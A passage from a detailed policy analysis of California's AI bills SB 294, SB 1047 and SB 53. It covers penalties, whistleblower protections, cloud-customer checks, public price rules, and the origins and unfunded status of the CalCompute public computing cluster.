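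The committee noted how often the bill relied on the word "reasonable" and wanted concrete benchmarks so that developers would know what to do. It said prosecutors needed benchmarks too, because a vague duty is hard to enforce. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

In June 2024 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed placing the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models, but Wiener later dropped the Division from the bill. Calvin attributed this to Anthropic's doubts that California could find the money and technical talent for a new regulator, which he thought were partly fair, and to the state's very large budget deficit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the final bill would instead have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and submit a statement of compliance to the Attorney General.

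### Whistleblowers

SB 294 had not mentioned whistleblowers. Under section 22607 of SB 1047, a developer could not stop an employee from giving the Attorney General information, or punish the employee for doing so, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaching its safety duties. Developers had to tell everyone working on covered models about these rights.

Much of this was already law under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which the clause refers to and which protects California employees who report legal violations to the government. SB 1047 added the notice to employees and let the Attorney General publish a complaint, or a summary of it, in the public interest. The bill did not require the Attorney General to remove the employee's name first, which might have discouraged some people from reporting.

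The clause protected employees but did not mention contractors, who often do safety testing. It covered breaches of the developer's duties but not dangers in general, so it would not have protected an engineer worried about a model below the bill's thresholds.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, believed the bill as it stood in August 2024 would have prevented a safety violation he said he witnessed in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly. In that incident, Microsoft deployed an OpenAI model early to a few thousand users. Taken literally, his claim is doubtful, because no known model had reached 10^26 operations by 2022 and the bill would not have covered this one. Still, his example shows that an employee may notice a safety problem long before a regulator does.

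### Enforcement under SB 53

Wiener's 2025 law, SB 53, has much smaller penalties. The text in AGORA sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a $100 million model, that is a tenth of SB 1047's limit for a first violation. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to a September 2025 California legislative committee analysis. A company can incur the penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about its safety work, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the law does not mention shutting down or deleting a model.

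SB 53 creates no Frontier Model Division. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. The office must publish anonymised findings every year, starting in 2027.

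The whistleblower rules are stronger than SB 1047's in some ways and narrower in others. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe even if the developer has broken no rule, and can go to federal authorities or a manager as well as the Attorney General. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but the Legislature removed them. Other employees still depend on the general protection in the Labor Code.

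## Cloud customer checks, public prices and CalCompute

Most of SB 1047's duties fell on developers, but the bill also dealt with the supply of computing power. Cloud companies would have had to check customers who rented enough of it to train a covered model. Cloud companies and developers would have had to publish their prices, and California would have planned a public computing cluster. SB 294 had proposed the customer checks and the public cluster, but not the price rule.

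### From cloud companies to computing clusters

SB 294's one sentence on Know Your Customer practices applied to "commercial cloud-computing vendors". Section 22604 of SB 1047, as printed in February 2024, applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", defined as a set of machines connected by data centre networking of over 100 gigabits, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same two figures, so the drafters probably took them from there.

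A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations in less than two weeks:

- 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds
- 10^6 ÷ 86,400 = about 11.6 days

Real clusters are slower. At 40 percent of the maximum, a reasonable rate for a large training run, the job would take about 29 days.

The definition's threshold is too high for its purpose. A leading AI chip of 2024 has a theoretical maximum of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format developers commonly use for training, so a system would need about 100,000 of them to count as a computing cluster. The earlier cost estimate was for training a covered model on 25,000 such chips in almost four months. That system has a quarter of the capacity in the definition, so its owner could have rented it out without checking any customers. The bill does not specify a number format,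 and chips work faster in less precise ones, but even at double the speed the 25,000 chips would fall short. A developer could therefore have avoided the checks by renting a smaller system for longer.

Public clusters were probably exempt as well. The duty applied to a "person", a term that excludes government bodies, so a state-run CalCompute would not have had to check its users under this section.

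### What the operator had to find out

The duties begin when a customer uses enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator needs written procedures for collecting:

- the customer's identity and business purpose;
- the means and source of payment, including any bank, card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- the email address and telephone details the operator used to verify the customer's identity;
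- the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers the cluster, with the date and time of each access.

The operator must validate this information every year. It must keep appropriate records of its checks for seven years and give them to the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General on request. It must also be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly in an emergency, though the bill does not define an emergency or specify who declares one.

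SB 1047's customer checks were far more detailed than the "prudent" practices in SB 294, but the bill did not require operators to report suspicious customers, whereas American banks have to report suspicious transactions to the government. An official would have had to ask for the records, and would have had little reason to ask about a training run nobody had mentioned. The checks would have been most useful after an incident, when investigators could have traced a model to whoever paid for the computers.

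The timing of the checks is also a problem. The section requires information about a "prospective customer", but an operator cannot log access by a customer who has not started. An operator also cannot always tell at the start how much computing power a customer will use. Someone who rents a tenth of a minimum-size cluster would need about 116 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, and could look like an ordinary customer for most of that time. A developer could also do half the training at one company and the rest at another. Each company might then supply too little computing power to trigger the checks, and the bill does not require them to compare records.

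Section 22604 oddly requires the operator to assess whether a prospective customer intends to use the cluster "to deploy a covered model", although the concern is plainly training. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, rents a cluster for training and plans to sell access to the finished model from its own servers. Alder could truthfully tell the operator that it would not deploy a covered model on the rented cluster. The wording would have done limited damage, because the operator also had to record Alder's business purpose, and an honest answer about that would have revealed the training run.

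Asking about deployment as well as training could help catch a thief who needed computers to run a stolen dangerous model. The thief would seldom have triggered the checks, though, because serving a model to a few people takes much less computing power than training it. The drafters most likely meant "train", or "train or deploy", and the mistake also appears in the official digest. In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the section's targets as "those providing the computing power to train such models". The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later described the shutdown requirement as the ability to stop any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. Wiener kept the customer checks through the year, and they are still in a late version of the bill.

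### Public price lists

Section 22605 requires a developer that sells access to a covered model to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule for each level of quality and quantity. The operator of a computing cluster must do the same for its machines. Neither may engage in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when deciding on prices or access.

The ban on discrimination adds little because it covers only conduct that other laws already forbid, though it would have let the Attorney General seek SB 1047's penalties as well. "Noncompetitive activity" is harder to interpret. The usual legal term is "anticompetitive", which refers to conduct that damages competition. A company that charges a high price because it has no rivals might be "noncompetitive" without violating antitrust law.

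The price lists could have changed the market more. Large cloud customers often negotiate their prices in private. A uniform schedule would still have allowed discounts for larger orders, but a company would have struggled to justify charging two customers different prices for the same order. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?*, Microsoft gave OpenAI preferential access to computing power, and Amazon did the same for Anthropic. Section 22605 might have forced Microsoft and Amazon to offer similar terms to rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the cloud companies could have argued that a deal combined with an investment was a different product.

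The rule could also have backfired. A cloud company that privately gave universities a discount would have had to include it in a uniform price schedule or stop offering it. Public prices can also make it easier for sellers to avoid undercutting one another when there are only a few of them.

The drafters seem to have written the rule for developers first and carelessly copied it for clusters. The cluster version makes prices subject to "the developer's terms of service", although the bill's definition of a developer expressly excludes computing clusters.

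Nobody has publicly explained who asked for the price rule. The best evidence points to Economic Security California Action, the co-sponsor most concerned with market power. Its press release *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), dated the day after the bill's introduction, mentions that SB 1047 would "require fair and transparent pricing". In the release, the group's director, Teri Olle, warned against AI that companies develop "to achieve market dominance". The timing also fits, since the price rule was absent from SB 294 in September but present in the bill that Wiener introduced after finding his sponsors.

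The claim that the group proposed the rule is still an inference. Wiener had his own reasons to want it, since SB 294's sixth finding had warned against concentrating power in a few corporations. His 2018 net neutrality law, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, had a similar aim.

Wiener dropped both the price rule and the customer checks from SB 53. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the law is titled "Artificial intelligence models: large developers" and places no duties on companies that rent computers to those developers.

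### CalCompute in the two bills

SB 294 described CalCompute as "a state-level version of a national research cloud", and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener wrote that California's public university system would house it. Under SB 1047, the Department of Technology "shall commission consultants" to create the cluster. The consultants would come from the universities, national laboratories, and any relevant professional associations or private companies, but the bill did not say that the universities would house it.

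The consultants' plan had to cover the existing cloud market and its prices, possible partners, and a process for choosing which projects to support. It also had to consider how to prevent harmful uses, and how California could draw on its computing power in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. The plan would also cover the state's technology workforce, including whether CalCompute would help keep skilled people in public jobs. SB 1047 required a "fully owned and hosted" platform with staff to run it and train its users, but did not specify a size, budget or opening date.

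The CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only once the Legislature appropriated money for them in a budget act. The fees developers paid to the Frontier Model Division could not have funded the cluster, because they could cover only the Division's own costs. The Department of Technology could accept donations, but only after the Legislature had contributed some money. The safety duties did not depend on this funding, so developers would have had to obey them even if the public cluster never opened.

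A useful cluster would have been expensive. Russell Wald, executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that even the universities with the most resources typically have only a few hundred advanced AI chips. At the realistic speed assumed in the earlier cost estimate, 300 chips would take about 26 years to perform 10^26 operations.

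The federal government's pilot for a National AI Research Resource is much larger. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Where Things Stand* puts its capacity at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, or around 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and calls this insufficient for the country's researchers. A single training run using the whole pilot at its theoretical maximum would take about ten months to reach SB 1047's threshold. New York's closest equivalent to CalCompute is Empire AI, a $400 million university consortium project.

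Wiener said in the sponsor's February release that CalCompute would let startups, researchers and community groups "participate in the development of large-scale AI systems". With a budget similar to New York's, they would more likely have trained smaller models, or modified and tested models that others had trained.

### Where the idea came from

The idea for CalCompute was already in SB 294, so Scott Alexander's claim in Astral Codex Ten that the economic co-sponsor came up with it does not fit the dates. Wiener said in a September 2023 release that CalCompute "builds on Stanford's National Research Cloud proposal". Wald's institute at Stanford had campaigned since 2020 for a federal cloud that would give academics the computing power and data they needed for AI research. SB 294 uses the phrase "national research cloud", which supports Wiener's account.

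Economic Security California Action, the co-sponsor, did not contradict this account. Its release put CalCompute in the headline and the safety rules further down, but Olle thanked Wiener "for spearheading this endeavor" and did not claim the idea for her group. Most likely, Wiener's office adapted a Stanford proposal, and the co-sponsor then became its main champion. The group may also have worked on the longer version in SB 1047. Alexander's sources came from the AI safety side of the campaign and probably first heard about CalCompute from the people promoting it. The UC CalCompute Coalition also starts its history of CalCompute too late, with SB 1047 rather than SB 294.

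### A public cloud and safety duties in one bill

Wiener himself combined the public computing cluster with the safety duties in September 2023. The sixth finding of SB 294 suggests he did so because safety rules might strengthen the largest companies, and a public cluster could give everyone else something in return. Combining them was also legally easy, because California's constitution limits each statute to one subject and "artificial intelligence" is broad enough to cover both.

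The best argument for joining them is that SB 1047 required developers to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons while the testing methods were still immature, and a public cluster would have let people outside the companies improve those methods. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit EleutherAI, told Marketplace that companies might not publish findings that could lead to regulation or lawsuits, and compared this with what tobacco companies did about lung cancer. Outsiders also cannot run many of the experiments they want to on closed models. EleutherAI had to build its own models to study how to prevent a model from giving people instructions for biological weapons.

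There was also a political argument for CalCompute, because it offered something to startups and academics in a bill whose safety duties would have cost developers money. It attracted a sponsor whose main interest was economic, too.

However, the bill's duties for developers and CalCompute could have worked independently. POLITICO described the February bill as one that "separately includes the development of a public cloud". The bill set definite duties for developers but offered startups only a possible benefit, and many startups fought it. Fei-Fei Li, who had helped to lead Stanford's campaign for the national cloud, also opposed SB 1047. CalCompute does not seem to have softened the opposition much, even among people likely to support it.

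Because CalCompute was in the same bill as the regulation of models, Newsom's veto blocked both, although his objections concerned the regulation. Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, complained in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025) that most of the coverage had been about safety while CalCompute was "hidden in the bill". Her argument for CalCompute did not depend on catastrophic risk. She wanted it as a public option, like the postal service, in a market that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated.

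After the veto, Dean Ball proposed breaking SB 1047 into "smaller, more manageable pieces" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten), such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. He did not mention CalCompute, but it would have been the easiest piece to separate because no other part of the bill relied on it. A separate bill might have spared CalCompute a year's delay, but it would still have needed money from the Legislature, which has turned out to be the harder problem.

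### CalCompute under SB 53

Wiener revived CalCompute before he revived most of the safety rules. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Primary Documents* lists an April 2025 Senate analysis of SB 53 that dealt with CalCompute and whistleblower protections. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, so the bill again combined the public cloud with regulation of developers, and this time Newsom signed it.

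The law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, establishes a consortium of 14 unpaid members within the state's Government Operations Agency. Four come from universities and national laboratories, four are technology experts, three represent labour organisations and three represent other interests such as consumer rights. The consortium must write a "framework" for CalCompute by 1 January 2027, including a cost estimate, funding ideas and a process for deciding who may use it. It dissolves when it submits the report, so someone else would have to build the cluster.

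| | SB 294 | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would guide or plan it | Academics, policymakers and industry experts | Consultants to the Department of Technology | A 14-member consortium |
| Home | Public universities and community colleges | Not specified | University of California, if possible |
| Main purpose | Safe and secure development of AI | Research into safe deployment; equitable innovation | Research that benefits the public; wider access to computing power |
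| Funding | Not mentioned | Appropriation in a budget act | Appropriation in a budget act or another measure |

SB 53 returns to something close to SB 294's choice of where to house CalCompute. It gives safety research less prominence than either earlier bill did. CalCompute must still advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but safety research is no longer its primary focus.

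The section on CalCompute has no effect until the Legislature provides money, so Marketplace overstated California's progress when it reported in October 2025 that the state had "launched an initiative called CalCompute". In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an independent group of University of California students, alumni and faculty, wrote that "No appropriation has yet been made." The coalition explained on its page *What the Consortium Does* that the state could not appoint the consortium's 14 members without an appropriation.

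The 2026–27 budget does not appear to have changed this. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May has five items for the Government Operations Agency, but none for CalCompute. *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026), in the State of California's summary of the enacted budget, includes $1 million to spread Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, to more departments, but nothing for CalCompute. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) doesn't list CalCompute either, though it is detailed enough to include $5 million for stadium lighting at Berkeley. A small sum could be missing from all three documents, but that is unlikely.

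The consortium will therefore almost certainly miss its deadline, which is less than four weeks away. In August 2026 the state's register of reports, the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed the due date but no report. If the Legislature provides money next year, the section will take effect after its deadline has passed.

Meanwhile, a private non-profit that calls itself CalCompute and shares the coalition's website has set out to write the report. In mid-2026 it appealed for about $13,700, with $3,700 for language model use and $10,000 for rented computing power. It described the report as "due to the California legislature", but the law gives that task to the consortium, so a private report could only inform the official one. The coalition's partners include the Economic Security Project and Encode (formerly Encode Justice),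 so part of the alliance behind SB 1047 still exists.

Some of the institutions SB 294 was meant to involve are going ahead without the state's cluster. Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reported on 23 November that some colleges were building data centres and designing AI products to rival ChatGPT. The University of California and the community colleges were discussing expanding this work, while continuing to use commercial providers.
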